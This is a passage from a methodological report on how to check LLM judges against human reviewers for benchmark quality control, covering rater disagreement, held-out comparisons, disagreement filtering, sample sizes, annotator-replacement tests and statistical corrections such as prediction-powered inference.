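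The 74% doesn't measure blind agreement, because the engineers formed their first view alone but assigned their labels after the analysis became available. The analysis may have changed some of their minds, and publishing their first views alongside their final labels would show how many. The engineers also reviewed only tasks the filter had flagged. If they knew this, they had a reason to expect a fault before they opened the task. Nobody in the campaign looked at the other 445 tasks, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. A random sample of perhaps 50 unflagged tasks, mixed in without telling the engineers, would have helped with both problems.

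Outsiders can't examine the question themselves. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published the findings of its two 2026 audits but not the labels for each task, and argues that no leaderboard should appear without such an audit trail. The 2024 votes support his position, since other teams could find the pattern of missed error messages only because OpenAI had released those votes.

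### When experts stay split

Careful, competent reviewers still disagree on some items. For HealthBench, a benchmark of AI answers to health questions, physicians judged whether answers met particular criteria, such as seeking missing context. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

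The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases. They said the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two physicians voting at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases, so kappa is only about 0.37. Most of the disputed cases also have no majority label, because 94.1% of all cases had exactly two reviewers.

Replacing the harshest or most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. They found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to how individual physicians respond to individual cases. This figure overstates the disagreement somewhat, because it also includes real differences in quality between the answers.

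A separate group process had marked some questions as missing context or ambiguously worded, and others as uncertain only because medicine has no settled answer.

| Type of question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians apparently had little trouble agreeing on how an answer should handle real medical uncertainty, but they disagreed about twice as often when the question left out something they needed to know. A third vote would break the tie on such a question without supplying the missing information, so rewriting the question is better when the builder can do it. Rewriting would still leave most of the disagreement in place, because the type of uncertainty accounts for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. None of the other features that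 Borgohain and Mariathas tried, including medical specialty and the wording of the criteria, explained much more.

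## Reanalyses of judge scores where reviewers disagree

A majority or median label looks the same whether the reviewers were unanimous or far apart. Two research teams found that hiding this disagreement can make an LLM judge look better than people when it isn't, and can lead a builder to choose the wrong judge.

### How often raters disagreed

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the CheckerBench team, re-examined the individual ratings in three software-engineering datasets. For each dataset, they used the published scores of the judge that had done best in the original study.

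| Dataset | Items | Raters per item | Scale | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries | 1,163 | 3 | 1–5 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | 0–4 | GPT-4 |
| Code readability | 124 | 9 | 1–5 | Mistral Large |

A commit message is the note a programmer attaches to a code change. Raters gave each message one score for how well it described what had changed and another for how well it described why. For the code summaries, they scored content adequacy, conciseness and fluency.

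He and colleagues sorted the items into three groups by how closely the raters agreed. They needed a different rule for each dataset, because nine raters almost never all give the same score.

| | High consensus | Partial consensus | Low consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for code summaries | All three agree | Two agree | All differ |
| Share of summaries, by criterion and language | 30–64% | 33–60% | 3–12% |
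| Rule for commit messages | All six agree | Scores span one point | Scores span two or more |
| Share of messages, "what" | 8.5% | 46.5% | 45% |
| Share of messages, "why" | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| Rule for readability | Five or more match the median | Three or four match | Fewer than three match |
| Share of snippets | 48% | 45% | 7% |

The shares partly reflect panel size, since six people are unanimous less often than three. Still, more than a third of the items fell short of high consensus on every criterion. All of these criteria involve opinions about quality, so reviewers probably disagree less often about plain defects.

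### Comparing the judge with a person

Studies of LLM judges often compare the judge's agreement with the pooled human label to the agreement between individual people. This comparison favours the judge, as in the ELBench ranking, because a pooled label is less noisy than one person's rating.

Suppose that every rater, human or LLM, answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and that their mistakes are independent. Two people then agree on 68% of items, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. The majority of three people is right on 89.6%, so the LLM judge agrees with that majority on about 74%. The judge's agreement rate is six points higher than the rate between two people, which makes it appear more accurate than a person even though the two are equally accurate.

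He and colleagues correct this by giving human raters the same advantage. They compare each rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. In the example, a fourth person compared with the majority of the other three would also agree on about 74% of items, so the judge would have no lead.

The next table gives Krippendorff's alpha for whole datasets. Alpha is similar to kappa but works with any number of raters, and the version used here weights large disagreements on a scale more heavily than small ones. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

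| Criterion | People with each other | Judge with the median | Held-out person with the median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Commit messages, "what" | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
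| Commit messages, "why" | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

With the usual comparison, the judge seems to do better than people on "why" and on readability. Compared with a held-out person, it does worse on all nine criteria, though only by 0.03 on "why", and the gap on readability could be due to chance. He and colleagues also compared them without a pooled label, treating the judge as one more rater. On average, people agreed more with each other than with the judge on every criterion, and again only the readability difference could be due to chance.

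The correction works poorly with three reviewers, which is how many a lot of benchmark builders use. Holding one out leaves two, and the median of two ratings isn't much steadier than a single rating. This is why the first and last columns are so close for code summaries. With yes-or-no verdicts, the remaining two reviewers can also tie. He et al. put the minimum at four raters, so a builder who wants to compare a judge with people could have a fourth reviewer label at least part of the sample.

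### Why contested items favour the judge

The judges' most impressive results came from the items that people disputed most. The table shows three of the criteria.

| Criterion | Consensus | People with each other | Judge with the median | Held-out person with the median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, "what" | High | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| | Partial | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| | Low | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
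| Commit messages, "why" | High | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| | Partial | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| | Low | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Content adequacy, Python | High | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| | Partial | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| | Low | −0.02 | 0.41 | −0.02 |

On the most disputed Python summaries, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human median fairly well, while people agreed with each other no better than chance. The held-out comparison doesn't change this. These results may seem to show that the judge can identify the right answer where people can't.

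But the way the items were selected could produce the same result. If two reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts and we keep only the items on which they disagree, their agreement with each other is 0%. Any third verdict must match exactly one of theirs, so a third rater's agreement with the two reviewers averages 50%, even if that rater tosses a coin. The coin's agreement is higher only because its verdicts weren't used to select the items.

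He and colleagues tested this by putting a person in the judge's place. They set aside one of the three raters and counted a summary as contested if the other two disagreed. The third rater "beat" the other two by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat them by only 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python. Its apparent advantage on contested summaries is therefore not evidence that it judges them better than a person would.

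Commit messages had enough raters for one group of three to decide which messages were contested and the other three to provide the ratings for the comparison. On contested "why" ratings, GPT-4's lead was 0.24 with the usual method, 0.06 against a held-out person and 0.03 with the separate groups. Treating GPT-4 as one more rater still gave it a small, statistically significant lead of 0.07, but that comparison used the same people to select the messages and to rate them.

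The same problem makes the comparison unfair to the judge on unanimous items, where agreement between people is 1.00 only because of how the items were chosen. When He and colleagues used five raters to decide which commit messages were clear, the sixth rater's agreement with them was 0.93 on "what" and 0.76 on "why". GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower. On readability, the same check cut Mistral Large's shortfall on the clearest snippets from 0.27 to 0.13, a gap that could be due to chance. The judges therefore probably trail people on clear items, but by less than the table shows.

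### Newer models and groups of agents

The original judges are old models, so He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two methods that combine several ratings. In CodeVisionary, several LLM agents write independent assessments and then negotiate a score. SE-Jury runs one model with several judging strategies and merges the results. Both methods ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini because a top model would have cost too much.

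| Judge | Conciseness, Java | "What" | "Why" | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| SE-Jury | −0.19 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.46 |
| Held-out person | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

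None of the five beat the original judge on more than four of the nine criteria. CodeVisionary did well on conciseness and readability but poorly on "why", so a builder couldn't have predicted from one criterion how it would do on another.

The results show that a more capable model, given an existing prompt, can agree with people less than the old model did. Newer models may still be better at judging, because the comparison favoured the original judges. He and colleagues reused the prompts from the original studies, which had picked the best of several models, in one case together with its prompt, by comparing scores on these same items. Alpha also penalises a judge that ranks items as people do but scores them all a point lower, which could explain some of the very low figures for conciseness. A builder could correct that offset with a few labelled examples or a different cut-off.

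### Items with more than one defensible answer

Some items have no single right answer, although this report has so far treated the median as a noisy estimate of one. A comment may be toxic in one culture and ordinary teasing in another, and a reviewer may consider both readings reasonable. Most labelling forms make the reviewer pick one, which survey researchers call forced choice. The alternative is to ask for every answer that could reasonably apply, which gives a "response set".

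Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that forcing raters to choose one label can cause judges to be ranked in the wrong order. In an invented example, 60 of 100 comments are clear and all raters agree on them. For the other 40, raters consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible, but answer "not toxic" when they must choose one.

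| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| View of the 40 comments | Plainly not toxic | Both answers defensible |
| Answer when forced to choose | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Agreement with people, forced choice | 100% | 60% |
| Agreement with people, response sets | 60% | 100% |

Forced choice ranks A first, even though B judges the comments exactly as people do except in how it breaks ties. If a website needs to hide every comment that most people could reasonably call toxic, B will hide the right ones and A will miss all 40.

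More forced-choice votes wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose 30% of reviewers choose "toxic" and 70% choose "not toxic". If everyone in the larger group thinks "toxic" would be unreasonable, only 30% of reviewers consider it defensible. If 30% of the larger group would also have accepted "toxic", a majority of reviewers consider it defensible (30% plus 21%, or 51%). The recorded votes are identical in both cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, proves that response sets can't be recovered from forced choices alone unless the form has an option for every combination of answers that a reviewer might find reasonable.

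That earlier version compared five models on toxicity ratings and reported that the judge chosen by standard validation performed 34% worse than the best choice. The final version instead used nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency, summary fluency and whether one sentence follows from another. Judges could be used to decide which outputs to block or to estimate how many outputs have some property. Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

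The models broke ties in very different ways. When a model had called a summary "not fluent", the chance that it would also accept "fluent" if allowed several answers ranged from about 10% to 53% across models. On this task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On another task, choosing by Cohen's kappa gave the best judge. In an example on the project's code page, Guerdan and colleagues show that the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks fourth under forced choice.

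The study's main weakness is that it collected no response sets from people. Guerdan and colleagues had only forced-choice votes, so they assumed various rates at which reviewers would also have accepted the other answer, and calculated the results for each. They based the range of rates on how the models behaved. If people would rarely accept both answers, forced choice has a smaller effect. The 31% is also the largest gap they found, not a typical one. They chose the toxicity comments from a range where people were known to disagree, which makes the problem look more common on that task than it would in a random sample.

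People can also disagree about the goal. The study scores a judge by whether it recognises every defensible answer, which favours measures built on response sets. If the website in the example wants to hide only what people call toxic when they have to decide, then A is the better judge. A benchmark builder must similarly choose whether to reject every question that some sensible reader could fault or only those that most reviewers would reject when pressed.

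Builders should tell reviewers what to do when two answers seem reasonable, ideally by offering a clearly defined "maybe" option, and should give the judge the same options. In Dr-CiK, the judges could answer "uncertain" but the reviewers could not. For existing datasets, Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 extra ratings, each with both a forced choice and a response set, recovered most of the benefit.

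The advice is less settled for builders who can't collect even those ratings. The earlier version recommends KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, but the main text and an appendix caption favour opposite ways of calculating it. The code page recommends a third measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence. All three compare the spread of human votes with the spread of the judge's answers over repeated runs, so they at least distinguish a 2–1 vote from a unanimous one.

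### Dropping the items people dispute

Some builders avoid these problems by dropping items on which reviewers disagree. This practice, called disagreement filtering, can greatly raise a judge's reported agreement without changing the judge.

Suppose three reviewers label 300 items. They are unanimous on 200 and split two to one on 100. The judge matches the majority on 95% of the unanimous items and 60% of the split ones.

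| | Items | Judge matches the majority | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Split | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All items | 300 | 250 | 83% |
| After dropping split items | 200 | 190 | 95% |

Removing the items where reviewers disagree raises the judge's reported agreement from 83% to 95% without changing any of its verdicts. Filtering can also change which judge ranks higher. A second judge that matches 93% of the unanimous labels and 75% of the split ones would score higher than the first on the whole set (87% against 83%) but lower after filtering (93% against 95%).

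The 83% isn't a perfect measure of the judge either, because majority labels on split items are often wrong. If each of three reviewers is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a unanimous label is right 98.5% of the time, but a two-to-one label is right only 80% of the time. Even a perfect judge would match only about 80% of the split labels, so some of the disagreements that filtering removes are due to the reviewers' mistakes.

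It matters a lot whether the builder is filtering disputed items out of the benchmark or out of the sample used to check the judge. The case for filtering the benchmark is strong. A test item needs an answer its builder can defend, and if careful experts can't agree on one, marking a model wrong for taking the minority view adds noise to its score. When several people have reviewed every item, it is reasonable to drop those that remain disputed after discussion, but the builder should report how many were dropped, since the remaining items may be easier or cover fewer topics.

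The check on the judge should include the split items. The judge will have to rule on contested items in the pipeline too, because the builder can't remove them without knowing which unlabelled items people would dispute. If a third of the pipeline's items are contested, the 83% is the relevant figure for users of the benchmark. The 95% applies only if something other than the judge can identify the contested items and send them to people. A panel of models might do this, but the builder would have to show that the models disagree on the same items that people do.

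Filtering out items on which reviewers disagree is particularly harmful when defects are rare. In the earlier voting example, three reviewers each catch 80% of defects and wrongly flag 10% of sound items. If 100 of 1,000 items are defective, the reviewers will split on 48 of the defective items and about 243 of the sound ones. Dropping those items removes almost half of the defects but only 27% of the sound items. The remaining defects are mostly ones that all three reviewers caught, so they are probably easier for a judge to catch too, and the judge's measured recall would rise without any improvement in the judge.

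Keeping only high-consensus items also makes the check less precise. He and colleagues calculate that it would leave 8.5% of the commit messages for "what" and widen confidence intervals by a factor of 1.3 to 2. As a compromise, they propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which keeps most items but gives less weight to those that people disagreed on. It uses three average distances for each item: *H* between two people's ratings, *J* between the judge's rating and a person's, and *R* between a random rating and a person's. The random ratings follow the overall frequencies of the human scores.

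HCA = Σ *w*(*R* − *J*) / Σ *w*(*R* − *H*), where *w* = max(0, *R* − *H*)

A judge scores 0 if it does no better than rating at random and 1 if it agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other. He et al. illustrate the calculation with three items rated on a five-point scale.

| Human ratings | Judge | *H* | *J* | *R* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
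| 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | Any | 2.67 | Any | 1.73 | 0 |

The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60. On the real commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.75 for "what" and 0.87 for "why". Some judges scored above 1 on readability, but those scores mean little because people disagreed so much that random ratings were nearly as close to a person's rating as another person's were.

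HCA is a milder form of disagreement filtering and has some of the same drawbacks. Contested messages make up half of the "why" dataset but get only 17% of the weight, so a judge could handle them badly and still score well. He and colleagues therefore recommend publishing HCA alongside the results for each level of consensus. A builder whose filter gives yes-or-no verdicts doesn't need a special measure and can report both rows of the earlier example, 95% on the two thirds of items where reviewers agreed and 60% on the third where they didn't. If the builder also publishes the individual votes, others can regroup the items or hold out a reviewer.

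## Statistical theory: how many human labels are needed and what they can correct

Even if reviewers agreed on every item, a small sample would leave a lot of doubt about a judge's accuracy. A few hundred labels are enough to measure its overall agreement with people, but it can take thousands to measure the share of defects it misses, which matters more for a filter.

### Where the figure of 385 comes from

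A common sample size for checking a judge is 385, the number Gong and colleagues labelled at each stage of DSEffi-Bench. It is the smallest random sample that estimates any percentage to within about five points. Suppose the judge agrees with people on a share *p* of all items, and people label *n* random ones. The measured share would vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), and about 95% of samples would land within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth. For a margin of error *e*, the builder therefore needs

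*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*².

Nobody knows *p* in advance, so builders usually assume the worst case, *p* = 0.5. With *e* = 0.05, the formula gives 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.2, which rounds up to 385. If the judge agrees with people on about 90% of items, 139 labels are enough for the same margin. The total number of items hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

However, *n* counts only the items that the percentage describes. For recall, those items are the defects, which are often rare. In the grammar benchmark from the first section, 5.5% of the sentence pairs were bad, so a random sample of 385 pairs would contain about 21 defects. A measured recall of 80% would then have a margin of about ±17 points.

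| Random labels, if 5.5% of items are defective | Defects among them | Margin on a recall of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 385 | 21 | ±17 points |
| 1,000 | 55 | ±11 points |
| 4,500 | 248 | ±5 points |

Labelling more of the items that the judge rejected, as Cho and Lee did, gives reviewers more defects but doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 10,000 items include 550 defects, and the judge rejects 600 items, including 440 of the defects. People could label all 600 and know the judge's precision exactly. But recall also depends on the 110 defects among the 9,400 accepted items, and people who labelled a random 385 of those would find only four or five. Finding five would be compatible with about 40 to 280 missed defects, so recall could be anywhere from 61% to 92%.

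A builder who wants to estimate recall should therefore use most of the labels on accepted items. A second judge can reduce the number of labels needed by flagging some accepted items as suspicious. People can then label a larger share of the flagged items, as long as the builder reweights the results.

### When the judge makes no mistakes

A judge that catches every labelled defect may still miss others. If it misses a share *r* of all defects, the chance that it catches all *n* of the labelled ones is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect record 5% of the time is

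*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 12 defects this is 22%, and for 300 it is 1%. A quick approximation for larger samples is 3 divided by *n*.

For false accepts, *n* is the number of items that people rejected, because a judge can't wrongly accept a sound item. Suppose a judge agrees with people on all 300 labelled items, 12 of which are defective. Its overall disagreement rate is probably below 1%, but it could still miss up to 22% of defects. The judges caught all four defects in ClaimDB's held-out set, but their miss rate could still be as high as 53%. Dr-CiK had 12 calibration tasks, so even a judge that caught 12 out of 12 defects at some stage could have a miss rate of up to 22%.

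To show that a judge misses fewer than 10% of defects, a builder needs at least 29 labelled defects and no misses. At a defect rate of 5.5%, finding that many defects takes about 530 random labels. The calculation treats the defects as independent. If ten faulty questions come from the same badly extracted fact, they are closer to one observation than to ten.

### A 96% score based on six defects

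Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, checked whether 40,840 references written by language models were fabricated. A program looked up each reference in scholarly and legal databases, and an LLM judge with web search checked those that the databases hadn't confirmed. Before using the judge at scale, Naboulsi required it to agree with at least 90% of labels assigned by hand without knowledge of its verdicts.

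On 50 references from a pilot, the pipeline agreed with 96% of the labels and passed. But 44 of the 50 references were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 88%, only four references fewer. McNemar's test, which compares two methods on the items where exactly one of them is right, gave a *p*-value of 0.125, the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way.

That *p*-value is possible only if the pipeline was right on all four references where the two methods differed. Both of its mistakes must then have been on fabricated references, so it caught four of the six. With so few fabricated references, its true recall could have been anywhere from about 30% to 90%.

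Naboulsi then labelled 150 references from the main study, chosen to include more fabrications. The pipeline caught 78% of the 73 fabrications in this sample, with a plausible range of 67% to 86%, and its precision was also 78%. Weighted for how the sample was drawn, its accuracy was 72%, against 55% for always answering "real", a difference far too large to be due to chance. This 72% is much better evidence that the judge works than the earlier 96%. The drop doesn't show that the judge got worse, because the references came from different models and the second round of hand-checking was stricter.

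The larger sample also exposed a fault outside the judge. If the databases confirmed a reference, the pipeline accepted it without showing it to the judge, but only 12 of 20 such references in the sample were correct. After Naboulsi had the judge examine 6,852 of them, the study's main estimate rose from 57% to 74%. This estimate is the share of answers with a fabricated reference when models trained to follow instructions were asked for citations. These figures all rest on one person's labels, so the rate of human error is unknown.

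### Testing whether a judge can replace a reviewer

Even with a precise agreement rate, the builder must still decide how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) suggests comparing the judge with individual human annotators. At least three annotators label the same items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, item by item, whether the LLM or that annotator agrees better with the others.

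Suppose the LLM and the left-out reviewer tie on 80 of 100 items with yes-or-no verdicts, the reviewer does better on 12 and the LLM does better on 8. Ties count for both, so the reviewer is at least as good on 92% of items and the LLM on 88%. The LLM doesn't have to match the reviewer exactly, because it is much cheaper. It "beats" the reviewer if a significance test shows that it trails by less than an allowance, ε (epsilon). Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

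In this example, the LLM trails the reviewer by four points. It still beats the reviewer comfortably with ε = 0.2, but not with ε = 0.1, because 100 items are too few to rule out a true gap of more than ten points. The test repeats this comparison for every reviewer, corrects for running several significance tests, and calculates the winning rate, which is the share of reviewers that the LLM beats. A winning rate of 0.5 or more justifies using the LLM, so with three reviewers it must beat at least two.

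Calderon and colleagues found that an LLM good enough to pass usually did so with 50 to 100 items when ε was 0.2, and with 100 to 150 when ε was 0.1. On eight of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models they tried passed with a plain prompt. On a ninth, models passed only when the prompt included labelled examples.

The allowance is a problem when defects are rare. Suppose three flawless experts label 100 items, 5 of them defective, and the judge accepts everything. Each expert does at least as well as the judge on all 100 items, and the judge does at least as well as each expert on 95. The gap of 0.05 is well within the expert allowance of 0.2, so the judge counts as beating all three experts even though it never finds a defect.

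Something similar happened in one of the datasets, where people gave summaries the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Only Mistral 7B passed on this criterion, although its ratings correlated worst with people's across the whole dataset. It passed because it gave the top score about as often as people did. Calderon and colleagues recommend giving rare labels more weight in such cases. If defects as a group counted as much as sound items, the judge that accepts everything would trail by 50 points and fail.

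The test is also easier to pass when the reviewers are poor, so anyone who uses it should report how well the reviewers agreed with each other. It doesn't suit projects where many reviewers each label a few items, because it needs the same reviewers throughout.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that last requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the LLM's label. It compares Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected agreement measure from the previous section, before and after the swap. By default, the LLM may increase disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by up to 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 before the swap, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44. The LLM passes if it stays within the limit in at least 95% of the draws.

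This version handles rare defects better. In the example with three flawless experts, replacing one expert's labels with "sound" on every item would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.5, and the judge would fail.

In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the simulated judges that were more accurate than people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. It needed more items for yes-or-no labels than for labels with several categories. On real data, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed with the default prompt. On one dataset of photographs, which has independent correct answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

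Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when people's alpha is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass if people barely agree with each other. They also point out that no such test can detect errors the LLM shares with the reviewers.

Both tests check whether a judge can replace a reviewer, which isn't quite what a filter needs. A filter that catches nearly every defect but rejects a third of the sound items could easily fail them, even if its builder can readily replace those items. A judge that is only about as good as one reviewer can also pass, even if the builder wanted the reliability of three.

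### Correcting a rate with the judge's known errors

A judge that fails these tests can still help to measure something, such as the share of sound items in a dataset. Take the scoring judge from the first section, which accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity, *q*₁) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity, *q*₀). If a share θ of the answers is correct, the judge will accept

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

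Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to correct for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, and it accepts 66% of all answers, the corrected share of correct answers is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6, or 60%. As a check, out of every 100 answers the judge would accept 54 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 incorrect ones, for a total of 66.

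The same arithmetic applies to a judge used as a filter. If those were benchmark items, 12 of the 66 it kept would be defective, or 18%.

Human labels are needed to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies any error in those estimates by about 1.7. For a judge with both rates at 60%, the divisor is 0.2 and errors grow fivefold. With 100 labelled correct answers and 100 incorrect ones, the 60% in the example would have a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 69%, no matter how many answers the judge had scored.

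That is wider than the interval of about ±7 points you would get by having people label 200 random answers and ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for the correction to give a more precise result than the human labels alone. None of the judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, although the stronger ones came closer.

The correction is more useful when the labels come from a different set of items than the new data. It allows the share of correct items to differ between the two sets, so a builder could label one batch and then estimate the defect rate of the next without new labels. The builder can also deliberately include extra defects in the labelled set. However, selecting items by the judge's verdict distorts both of the judge's error rates unless the builder reweights the results.

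The correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same on the new answers, and they can change in many ways. For example, if the judge makes more mistakes on long answers and the new answers are longer, the correction will be wrong. In that case, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for short and long answers, which takes more labels.

In Naboulsi's study, the judge began to search less thoroughly after checking about 16,500 of 31,980 references. The share it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, though the mix of references had hardly changed. Its search effort later recovered, but the share stayed near 50%, and Naboulsi couldn't establish why. Human labels from the early part of such a run could give the wrong correction for the rest. A builder can guard against this by sampling items to label from the whole run and having the judge repeat some early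 items at the end.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses human labels to correct the judge's average. In its basic form, it takes the judge's average score over all items and adds the average of human label minus judge score on a random labelled subset. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free software package that applies the method to nine common statistical tests and to confidence intervals.

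Suppose a judge rejects 14% of 2,000 items. People label a random 100 of them and reject 5. The judge rejects the same 5 plus 8 others, so its rejection rate on the labelled items is 13% rather than 5%, which is 8 points too high. Subtracting those 8 points from 14% gives a basic estimate of the defect rate of 6%.

For a judge this strict, the basic method gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone, because the false rejects add noise. The version in evalstats therefore gives the judge a weight between 0 and 1, based on how well its verdicts track people's. Here the best weight is about 0.4. The judge rejects 14% of all items and 13% of the labelled ones, so the human estimate of 5% rises by 0.4 times that one-point difference, to 5.4%. A useless judge gets a weight near 0, which leaves the estimate close to the one from the human labels alone.

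The benefit depends on the squared correlation between the judge and people, ρ². With *n* labelled items out of *N*, the labels are worth about as much as

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

labels without a judge. In the example, ρ² is about 0.35, so the 100 labels do the work of about 150. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The package requires at least 15 labels for each group being compared, and Arawjo advises 30. With a defect rate of 5%, though, 30 random labels would contain one or two defects, which is too few to learn much about the judge's errors.

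The method is most useful when a builder compares groups, such as when checking whether a new prompt produces fewer defects than the old one. A judge can agree well with people overall and still slightly favour one group, and in a large sample that bias can look like a significant difference. In Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no scores, uncorrected scores from a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false findings about 37% of the time, compared with the intended 5%. With five-point ratings, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect.

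Bias can also hide a real difference. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, which uses invented data, a writing instruction improves feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also makes it shorter. Because the judge scores longer texts higher, its scores show no improvement. With just 15 human labels per version, the corrected estimate of the improvement is 1.4 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 2.3.

The method relies on random sampling. If reviewers choose items that look interesting or are quick to read, they will measure a different bias from the one that needs correcting. The labels must also be separate from those used to tune the judge, because overfitting to the tuning labels would make the correction too small.

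Perfect agreement can also mislead. If the judge matches people on all 30 labelled items, the method makes no correction and treats the judge as flawless, although the judge's error rate could be nearly 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each group's labelled set, one false accept and one false reject, and disclosing them.

### Planning the number of reviews

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same relationship into a way to plan a study. The builder first works out how many human reviews the study would need without a judge, *n*\*. The LLM then judges all *N* items, and people review a random subset of *n*. The precision will match that of *n*\* human reviews if

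*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1) / (1 − ρ²)).

Kim's example has a target of *n*\* = 200 reviews and a ρ² of 0.70. If the LLM judges 2,000 items, people need to review only 65. If people review 100 items, 400 LLM verdicts are enough. Beyond a certain point, more verdicts barely help, because the number of human reviews can't fall below *n*\*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 in this example.

The reduction in labels is smaller for a typical filter. With the strict judge from the previous example and 10,000 items, the number of human labels needed for a five-point margin of error falls from 385 to about 250. This calculation is for an average, such as the overall defect rate, so measuring recall still requires the same number of labelled defects.

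A bad judge makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, because the builder chooses items for human review at random, with known probabilities. The main risk is overestimating ρ², which is usually estimated from a small pilot. If Kim's builder plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, the 65 reviews will give the precision of about 126 reviews instead of 200.

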